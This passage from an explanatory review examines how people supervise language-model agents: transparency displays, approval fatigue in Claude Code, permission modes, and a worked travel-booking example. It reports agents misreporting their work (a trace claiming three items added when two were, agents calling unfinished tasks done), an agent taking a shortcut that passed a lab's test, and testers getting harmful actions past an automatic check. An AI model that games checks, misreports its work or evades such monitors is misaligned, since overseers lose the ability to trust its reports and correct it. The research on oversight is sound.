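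The experiment also did not test how people coped when a lower degree of automation failed, and Wickens acknowledged that the full experiment "remains to be done". It would compare low and high degrees of automation, each with and without the transparent display, at a first unexpected failure. If the display closed the gap between low and high automation, operators could have the benefits of high automation without coping worse when it failed. If it helped both groups equally, operators who did less of the work would still cope worse.

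In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, which Wickens also described, some people steered by hand along a guidance line, while others let an autopilot follow it. After six faultless trials, wrong coordinates sent the line into a table. People using the autopilot had performed best in the routine trials but did worst when the line was wrong. The line alone helped less in normal operation but did little harm when it was wrong.

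Transparency has also helped drivers take over from automation. The National Academies cite a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues in which displaying a system's uncertainty improved drivers' trust and the way they took over, but also increased their workload.

### Getting the operator to look

None of these displays can help an operator who doesn't look at them. Wickens used a model called SEEV to predict where people look, based on salience, effort, expectancy and value:

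tendency to look = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a display stands out, and effort is how far the eyes have to move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to happen there, and value is how important the display is to the task. Suppose a panel listing an agent's uncertainties scores 1 for salience, 3 for effort, 1 for expectancy and 4 for value. Effort is subtracted from the sum of the other three, so the total is 3. A map with scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3 totals 8, so the operator will look at the map far more often, even though the panel is more valuable. Moving the panel beside the map might cut its effort score to 1 and raise its total to 5.

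When an agent is more reliable, operators are more likely to overlook the panel showing its uncertainty, because the panel seldom changes and they come to expect nothing new there. According to Wickens, people rarely look at a display that seldom changes and sits at the edge of their view, even when they value its information.

People made no more accurate decisions when Tatasciore and colleagues let them choose whether to see more information than when the display was fixed. They chose the more transparent display on 41 percent of missions, and did so more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when more was at stake. An operator who relies on asking for information will tend to miss the agent's mistakes on missions that look easy.

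An alert can prompt the operator to look at the display when the agent is uncertain or near its limits. This works only if the agent can detect those conditions, and the National Academies called for research on cases where an AI system cannot.

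## Studies of people supervising language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

In most of the transparency experiments, an agent recommended something and waited for an answer. A language-model agent, which is built on a large language model, also plans and takes actions for a user, such as editing files or filling a shopping basket, and it may take dozens of steps before it finishes.

A language-model agent typically begins by showing the user a plan, which the user can often edit. As it works, it adds to a trace, a running record of its steps that may include screenshots. It asks for approval before certain actions, such as making a payment or running a command, and ends with a result and a summary. The agent writes much of this itself, so if it makes a mistake, its account of the work may also be wrong.

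### Finding errors in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

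Adding a pizza to a shopping basket went better, with one failure in nine attempts. In the failed attempt, the participant believed the trace, which listed three added items when the agent had added only two.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing a long trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the cited text and 65 percent with the specification. But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, though an agent can carry out a step badly even when its sequence of steps is sensible.

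For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace and compared this interface with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged two correct and two wrong answers with each interface. They were right about 37 of 48 answers (77 percent) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (73 percent) with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

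Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Green check marks may have contributed, because the interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace indicated it was, even if the trace was wrong. The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit.

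### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied web pages that steer people into choices they might not want, for example with a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each website contained one of 16 kinds of manipulation. Participants could pause the recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

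People avoided ten of the manipulations more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. The largest gain was on pre-ticked boxes, which 33 percent avoided alone and 80 percent when supervising. For pages that wrongly implied people had to register, avoidance fell from 40 percent alone to 25 percent when supervising.

However, some of the improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors had most of their trouble with those five, avoiding them between 25 and 82 percent of the time. Supervisors also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoids the manipulation but leaves the user's request unfinished.

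People avoided more manipulations while supervising but seemed to notice fewer. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of tasks they did alone. The difference is small and relies on self-reports, but the interviews support it. Several participants had looked only at the item the agent selected, and one "did not even see other ones". The agent's choice worked like the cues in Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's search experiment, which drew attention away from unmarked targets.

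The display also made supervision harder. Eight participants said they often missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live page. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

### Waiting a minute for the agent

Unlike Tang's participants, who had agreed to watch, people in ordinary use also have to decide whether watching is worth their time. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched for errors, though many found the trace hard to follow, and eleven switched to other work. They could not plan their time because they didn't know how long the agent would take.

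The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user didn't specify, suggests ideas, and answers questions without interrupting the agent. Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or a small web application. They waited for the agent 119 times in all, typically for a little over a minute.

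With Sidecar, participants spent 13 percent of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, down from 35 percent without it. They also felt more involved in what the agent was doing, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 3.5, but their rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Six participants said Sidecar had helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working.

Endsley would expect people to benefit from having something relevant to do, but the experiment did not test whether they understood the agent better or caught more of its errors. Time on the tab is also a poor measure of attention to the agent, since many participants said they attended more to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. Five participants gave novelty as a reason for their interest, so that interest might fade after a few weeks.

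### Agents in a fly laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well coding agents could do its routine analyses. They divided oversight into steering the agent beforehand, monitoring it while it runs and auditing the work afterwards.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they audited the agent's steps. With a different fly, the shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result.

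Auditing takes time, though. Passi and Singh cite another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about US presidents' birthplaces. A user reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour just to read them.

For monitoring, the lead researcher on the project used a plot of the positions of a fly's front legs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the two lines on the plot should alternate too. If they don't, a biologist can see at a glance that the analysis has gone wrong. Woods's group wanted displays of this kind. But the plot can still look normal when an agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen when it moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

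When steering the agent, the scientists had to decide how much to tell it. A short prompt left the agent to choose a method, while a detailed one supplied so much of the method that the scientists wondered what the agent's success would prove. For an ordinary user, writing detailed instructions uses up some of the time saved by delegating. It may also help the user stay aware, because working out the method involves some of the thinking that keeps people aware, but the fieldwork did not test this.

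Passi and Singh concluded that users can intervene in time only if they know enough about the agent, can observe its work and have real control over it. Their cases show how errors can escape notice, but not how often this happens. The overseers were scientists looking for faults, so a busy user would probably have missed more.

Some agent developers see transparency mainly as a tool for themselves. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organization who had built multi-agent systems for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*. Some wanted detailed logs for finding bugs, while others wanted users to know a system's limits or wanted records for auditors. One thought it was too early to design transparency for end users, and another said developers usually think about it only after something goes wrong. The "catch-22" was that customers want proof that a system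 works before they care about transparency, but they need transparency once they depend on the system. These priorities may help explain why many traces resemble debugging logs.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most data on how often users approve what an agent proposes. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take individual actions but rejected 39 percent of its plans.

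A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. Rejecting a plan doesn't prove vigilance either, because the user may want something different.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

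The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so the testers and the check together would have stopped just under 90 percent. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepted that constant requests do not make people safe but pointed out that the check missed 11 percent.

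An approval request can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports and uninformative requests to 31, with some overlap.

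Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarizes an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of the agent's turns to about 9 percent. Both can rise together because a user who has approved everything in advance can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

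Anthropic suggests, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users gradually come to trust the agent, though some may just be changing a default setting they dislike. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. The figures show that users rely on the agent, but any of these factors could explain why. They don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments.

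Approval rates also rose among people reviewing agents' finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Meanwhile, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

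Yu and colleagues thought declining scrutiny was the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But if the agents had started writing code with fewer faults, reviewers would have approved more and commented less even while checking just as carefully. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers did not measure code quality.

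It is unclear whether developers who review code carefully are also careful about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied code review and action approval separately, although a developer using an agent has to do both. Interviews with 17 developers, summarized in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), suggest that people usually spot-check an agent's work instead of reviewing all of it.

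### What the studies measured

None of these studies tested situation awareness directly, as SAGAT does. They recorded behaviour or opinions that bear on different levels of it:

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Level of awareness | Was awareness measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Whether people judged answers correctly | 2 (comprehension) | No, inferred from accuracy |
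| Tang and colleagues | Whether people noticed a manipulation | 1 (perception) | Only by self-report |
| Pu and colleagues | Time on the agent's tab and ratings of involvement | 1 and 2 | No, inferred from behaviour and ratings |
| Passi and Singh | How scientists discovered faulty methods | 2 | No, inferred from observation |
| Naik and colleagues | Builders' opinions about transparency | None directly | No |
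| Anthropic, experiment | Whether testers refused a dangerous command | 1 and 2 | No, inferred from refusals |
| Anthropic, usage data | Approvals and interruptions | 1 and 2 | No, and the link is weak |
| Yu and colleagues | Approvals and comments on code | 1 and 2 | No, inferred from review behaviour |

The largest gap is at level 3 (projection), because no study scored people on predicting what the agent would do next. Researchers could easily adapt SAGAT to do this by asking the user which file the agent is editing, why, and what it will do next. They could check the first answer against the log and the last by letting the agent continue. In an experiment like Anthropic's, such questions could also distinguish testers who never read the dangerous command from those who read it but didn't understand it.

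### How supervising an agent differs from flying

A user can usually pause an agent to work out what it is doing, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft in mid-air. Approval requests can also wait until the user is ready. Slow recovery, a major drawback of automation in the experiments with pilots and drivers, therefore matters less here, and failing to notice a problem matters more. A user who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to pause the agent, and Claude Code's median turn of about 45 seconds is long enough for an agent to delete a folder while the user is reading email.

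Users can also undo many of an agent's actions, such as edits to a document with saved versions, but they can't always reverse a payment, recall a sent message or restore a deleted file that had no backup. Even a reversible error does harm if nobody finds it. The fly laboratory could have corrected a one-frame shift at any time if someone had known about it.

Anyone can start using an agent without the kind of training that airline pilots get for their aircraft. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience could direct it through complex technical work. A user who can't read code may perceive every step in a trace without understanding any of them. Most participants in the interface studies worked for technology companies, so they probably caught more errors than the general public would.

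Users also change their minds about what they want. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that was good enough. A flight crew has much less freedom to change what counts as a successful landing, so experimenters can score its performance more easily.

Four of Pu's participants described running several agents at once. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study took almost four minutes on average to judge one answer, and still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. If each agent delivered a result every ten minutes, a user working at that pace could check the work of two agents but would fall behind with three.

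## Applying the principles to an agent that acts for a user

In this invented example, a family of four is due to fly from Boston to Lisbon on 3 July and return on 10 July. A school then moves one child's exam to 5 July, and a parent asks an agent to find later dates and keep the cost down. The agent can read and send the parent's email, edit the family calendar and pay with a saved card. The children's grandmother has booked a trip to Lisbon from 3 to 12 July to join them. She told the family by phone, so the agent has no record of it.

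### Deciding what to delegate

Endsley's advice to automate routine actions first suits most of this errand. The agent can find the bookings in the parent's email, read the fare rules, search for dates and fill in forms. The parent should keep control of the choice of dates, the payment and any messages to other people. A silent agent would treat the original request as permission for all of these actions.

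A rough calculation shows which steps the agent should ask about first. Suppose the agent gets 2 percent of steps wrong and the parent, when asked, catches half of those errors. If a wrong calendar entry takes two minutes to correct, asking about each entry saves 1.2 seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes to read the question. Asking before a non-refundable payment of $460 saves $4.60 on average, which is probably worth a minute of the parent's time.

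*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes explicit rules of this kind for air traffic control. The system would weigh how serious a problem is, how much time remains, whether the action is reversible, who has authority and how confident the system is. It would then inform the controller, recommend an action, recommend one urgently or offer one that the controller can accept in one step. It would never act alone, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The paper is a design proposal and includes no test with controllers.

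### Showing the options first

The agent finds two sets of dates. An interface built on the principles would show what each involves before recommending either:

| | 6–13 July | 10–17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Flight changes | $460 | $200 |
| Hotel | Same hotel, no charge | Different hotel, $180 more |
| Total extra cost | $460 | $380 |
| Calendar | Clashes with a dentist's appointment | No clashes |
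| Can't be undone | Flight change | Flight change |

It would also state that the agent had checked only the parent's email and calendar. Seeing the dates side by side would give the parent a good chance of remembering the grandmother. She would overlap with the family for six nights if they left on 6 July, but only two if they left on 10 July.

A silent agent would pick 10 July because it is cheaper, then report that it had moved the trip and saved $80. The report would be accurate but would not remind the parent of the grandmother. Recommending 10 July before showing the alternatives would be little better, since the parent might accept that date as readily as pilots accepted poor routes in the flight-planning experiment.

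### Checkpoints and a forecast

Suppose the parent chooses 6 July. The agent now has to move the hotel booking, change the flights, update the calendar and email the pet-sitter, which might take 40 actions. If it asked before each one and the parent took 10 seconds to judge each request, approvals would take almost seven minutes. If it asked only before changing the hotel, paying the airline and sending the email, and the parent spent a minute on each, approvals would take three minutes. The parent could also judge these decisions more easily than a request to click a particular button.

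The agent should confirm that the hotel has a room for the new dates, then pay for the flights, and only then cancel the old room. A silent agent might cancel the room first and then find that the flights had sold out. The agent should also stop if the facts behind the parent's decision change. If the flight change now costs $620, for example, the parent may prefer 10 July after all.

Between checkpoints, the display could forecast the next irreversible action: "Next step that can't be undone: pay the airline $460, in about two minutes. Your hotel booking has not changed." This supports projection and shows the parent how long there is to intervene. A spinning circle with the words "Working on your trip" would not provide this information. The forecast can be wrong if the agent misreads the fare rules, so the software should take those rules directly from the airline where it can.

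When the agent finishes, the interface should show the airline's and the hotel's own confirmations. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users that the agent may report a task as done when it isn't. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence from outside the model's account can confirm it, so a summary written by the agent isn't enough.

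### What rests on agent studies and what on analogy

Studies of people supervising agents support only some of this advice. The rest comes from cockpits, control rooms and laboratory tasks:

| Recommendation | Evidence from language-model agents | Evidence carried over by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate routine steps first | No direct test | Students gained most from help with carrying out actions |
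| Show options before recommending | No direct test with agents that act | Flight-planning and icing experiments, and a study of AI advice on house prices |
| Ask about a few important decisions | Indirect: Claude Code users rejected far more plans than single actions | Research on frequent alarms |
| Keep queues short | No direct test | Students who queued actions recovered slowly |
| Have few settings and show the current one | No direct test | Mode errors in cockpits and cars |
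| Announce changes of setting | No direct test | Pilots missed mode changes they had not commanded |
| Forecast the next irreversible action | No direct test | Experiments on displays of an agent's predictions |
| Show outside evidence of the result | Users believed false traces, and scientists found hidden errors by auditing | The *Royal Majesty*'s officers checked their position against its faulty source |

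The analogy is probably weakest for short queues, because the parent can pause the agent. Checkpoints matter here mainly because some actions can't be undone. The analogy is stronger for modes, because people booking flights can forget a setting just as pilots can.

### Permission settings as modes

An agent's permission settings are modes, because the same email may go out at once under one setting and wait for approval under another. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings for its browser agent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four for connected services such as email and calendars, though not every user sees all four. Google describes a single procedure, in which the user approves a plan and then confirms certain steps.

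| | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT with connected apps | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Manually approve; Automatically approve; Skip all approvals | Always ask; Allow read actions; Allow low-risk actions; Allow all actions | One procedure |
| Emailing the pet-sitter | Asks, runs a safety check or goes ahead, depending on the setting | May ask, depending on the setting | Aims to ask |
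| Paying the airline | Prohibited under every setting | May ask or refuse, depending on the setting | May ask the user to take over |

All three companies therefore treat payment as special, as the principles would suggest. The settings fit the advice on modes less well.

"Manually approve" works differently in Claude's two side panels. In the older one, the user approves a plan and Claude works within it, asking again only before sensitive actions. In the newer one, Claude works without a plan and asks before each action. A user who learned the setting in one panel would expect the wrong behavior in the other.

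ChatGPT users can give each connected account its own setting, so the agent might need permission to write from a parent's personal address but not from the work address. The "Allow low-risk actions" button on an approval request approves the current action and also changes the setting for future ones, so a parent who only wanted to approve a calendar entry could change how the agent behaves next month. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, lists three more settings for files and commands on the user's own computer. One of them has different names in the menu and in the app's settings.

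Google has two Stop buttons that do different things. Gemini Spark, its agent for longer tasks, can use the browser feature. If the user presses Stop in the browser's side panel, Spark looks for another way to continue and may switch to a browser on Google's computers. To cancel the task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box. A parent who noticed a wrong date and pressed Stop in the side panel might close the laptop while Spark continued the task.

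Claude also changes its own level of independence. If the safety check keeps blocking its actions under "Automatically approve", Claude goes back to asking before each step. Anthropic gives the thresholds for its coding agent, Claude Code, as three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is adaptive automation triggered by an event, and it returns control to the user when the work has become unusual, which is safer than the reverse. But when the user approves the action that Claude asks about, automatic approval resumes. A clearer design would ask separately whether to allow the action and whether to resume automatic approval.

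Claude Code shows its current mode in a status bar, as Endsley's principle of salience requires, but users have six modes to keep track of. Pressing Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan, so a user who meant to choose a more cautious mode could start the work instead. Limits that users state in conversation can also lapse. If someone types "don't push" (meaning don't upload the code), the safety check enforces it only while the software keeps that message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a permanent rule.

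The family's agent probably needs only two settings, "Ask before paying, cancelling or messaging" and "Ask before every step". Adding a setting that let the agent act without asking would spare the parent only three questions on this errand. The agent should display the current setting beside the forecast and give a reason for any change, such as "Asking before every step because the hotel's site requested your passport number".

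### Does oversight wear people out?

Better questions may not help if people gradually stop thinking about them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that present designs cause this, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent has to follow a long record, judge specialized steps and approve one request after another, while getting less practice at the work itself.

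They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plant operators did not face. Companies may count users' approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating agents. If tired users readily approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training could favour such plans, which would further discourage scrutiny.

Their remedies go beyond the display. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related actions in a batch. Employers could plant known errors to test whether overseers still catch them, schedule breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI. Only some of these remedies suit a family booking a holiday. Planting errors in the booking would be a bad idea, but asking the parent which dates would be best before showing any prices takes almost no effort and might remind them of the grandmother.

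Mitchell and colleagues make this argument in a position paper, and their evidence on lost skill comes largely from people using AI for tasks such as writing, rather than from long-term studies of people overseeing agents. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but a single session is too short to show that skills decay. The feedback loop is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured. The argument is strongest for developers who supervise agents all day, and weaker for a parent who changes a booking twice a year and has little skill to lose.

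They argue that better tools are necessary but won't solve the problem alone, though they expect some readers to disagree. They point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can relieve a reviewer's fatigue. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

### Protection that does not depend on watching

Designers can also respond to inattentive users by relying on them less. They can limit what an agent can access, check its actions automatically, make those actions reversible and let people review the result.

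Anthropic has also published evidence for automatic checks from Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. It reported serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic checks. But users were not randomly assigned to a setting, and another AI model graded the harm, so differences in the work or the grading could explain part of the gap. When outside testers tried to get harmful actions past the check, it missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

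Automatic checks can also trigger human review. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes software that writes medication instructions for patients and sends them to a human reviewer if, for example, the dose contradicts the medical record. The paper reports no user study. The family's software could similarly compare the dates on the flights, hotel and calendar, and alert the parent only if the dates didn't match.

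Limits on access work even if nobody is paying attention. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a separate browser for the agent that doesn't include the user's tabs and logins. The parent could give the agent a card with a $500 limit and let it read only messages from the airline and the hotel. Zhu and Cai recommend widening an agent's authority only where there is evidence that its access is limited, that someone can detect its failures, and that recovery is safe.

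These protections catch different errors. The card limit would stop a $4,000 payment but not a booking for the wrong day, which the date comparison would catch. Neither would catch the choice of 10 July, because the price and dates would pass both checks. If the airline allowed free changes for 24 hours, the parent could still fix that mistake after dinner, but would have to remember the grandmother in time.

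For an errand like this, limits, checks and an undo option seem better than asking a parent to watch 40 actions. The parent still has to compare the options, because only the parent knows the missing fact. The parent therefore needs to understand the situation when choosing the dates and again before paying, but not continuously in between.

Google's advice is closer to continuous awareness. It tells users of the browser agent that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to protect themselves. Yet Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* promotes an agent that works "even while you're sleeping". Google says Spark is designed to ask before spending money or sending emails. This is a sensible safeguard, but approving those actions is not the same as monitoring the task.

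### Can awareness last if the agent keeps changing?

In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) question the theory of team situation awareness, which extends Endsley's three levels to people who work together. In that theory, teammates coordinate well when they notice, understand and expect compatible things, and they correct their differences as they work. Lou and colleagues think this correction may fail with agents because an agent can change course mid-task, its fluent statements may have little evidence behind them, and its priorities may shift as the company updates it or it remembers more about the user.

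Suppose the family chose the cheapest trip last year, and the agent now puts price first. It shows mostly cheap flights, the parent picks one, and the agent takes this as more evidence that price matters most. After a few trips, direct flights no longer appear. The parent and the agent agree about every booking, but the parent doesn't know the ranking has changed. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling", in which people share an accurate view of the task but lose control over how the agent decides.

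Companies can also change an agent's behaviour directly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. A user who had never chosen a setting could have got fewer questions from the agent than a week earlier.

Lou and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment showing how often such drift happens. They keep Endsley's three levels as a description of what people need to know, but question whether awareness lasts once people have it. Endsley partly anticipated this when she argued for real-time displays of systems that learn. But the interface would also have to show the ranking rule, such as "Cheapest first, based on your last three trips", and let the parent change it, because even a perfect live view of the booking would not reveal that the ranking had changed.

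They also suggest requiring fresh human authorization before an agent goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to other systems. The checkpoint before payment already covers irreversible commitments. Under the other two conditions, the agent would also have to ask before adding a rental car that nobody requested or handing the hotel booking to another company's agent.

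### Testing the forecast

The case for forecasting the agent's next irreversible action rests on analogy so far, but an experiment could test it. Each participant would use an agent to change eight trips on simulated travel sites, with a bonus that depended on the outcome. A second task, such as answering email, would give them a reason to look away. The agent would handle the first seven trips correctly. On the eighth, it would start to cancel the old hotel room before booking a new one, and participants would have to notice and stop it.

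All participants would have the same agent, plan and running record of its actions. One group would also see the forecast. A second would see an equally noticeable message about the last completed step, and a third would see no extra message. The second group is important because any new message, whatever its content, might draw people's attention back to the agent.

The main measure would be how many people stopped the agent before it cancelled the room. If 30 percent did so without the forecast and 50 percent with it, researchers would need about 93 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need about 280 people in all, or somewhat more to allow for several comparisons. Showing each person many failures would require fewer people but would put them on their guard.

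Researchers should also count how often people stopped the agent during the seven correct trips. If the forecast increased those stops just as much, it would have made people more cautious without making them better at recognizing trouble. Separate participants could answer SAGAT-style questions about what the agent would do next and whether they could undo it, because asking the main groups might prompt them to look for the answer. If people with the forecast answered correctly but still failed to stop the agent, the remaining problem would be something other than awareness, perhaps a Stop button that was hard to find.
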